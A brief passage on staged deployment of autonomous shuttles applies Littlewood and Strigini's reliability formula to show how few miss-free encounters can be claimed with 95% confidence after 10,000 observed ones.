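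Without other evidence, the stages of deployment are short. After 10,000 encounters without a miss, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 95% confidence of no misses in only the next 526. A fleet of 50 shuttles would have that many encounters in about four days, so the developer would start with a few vehicles and rely on earlier evidence to justify longer stages.
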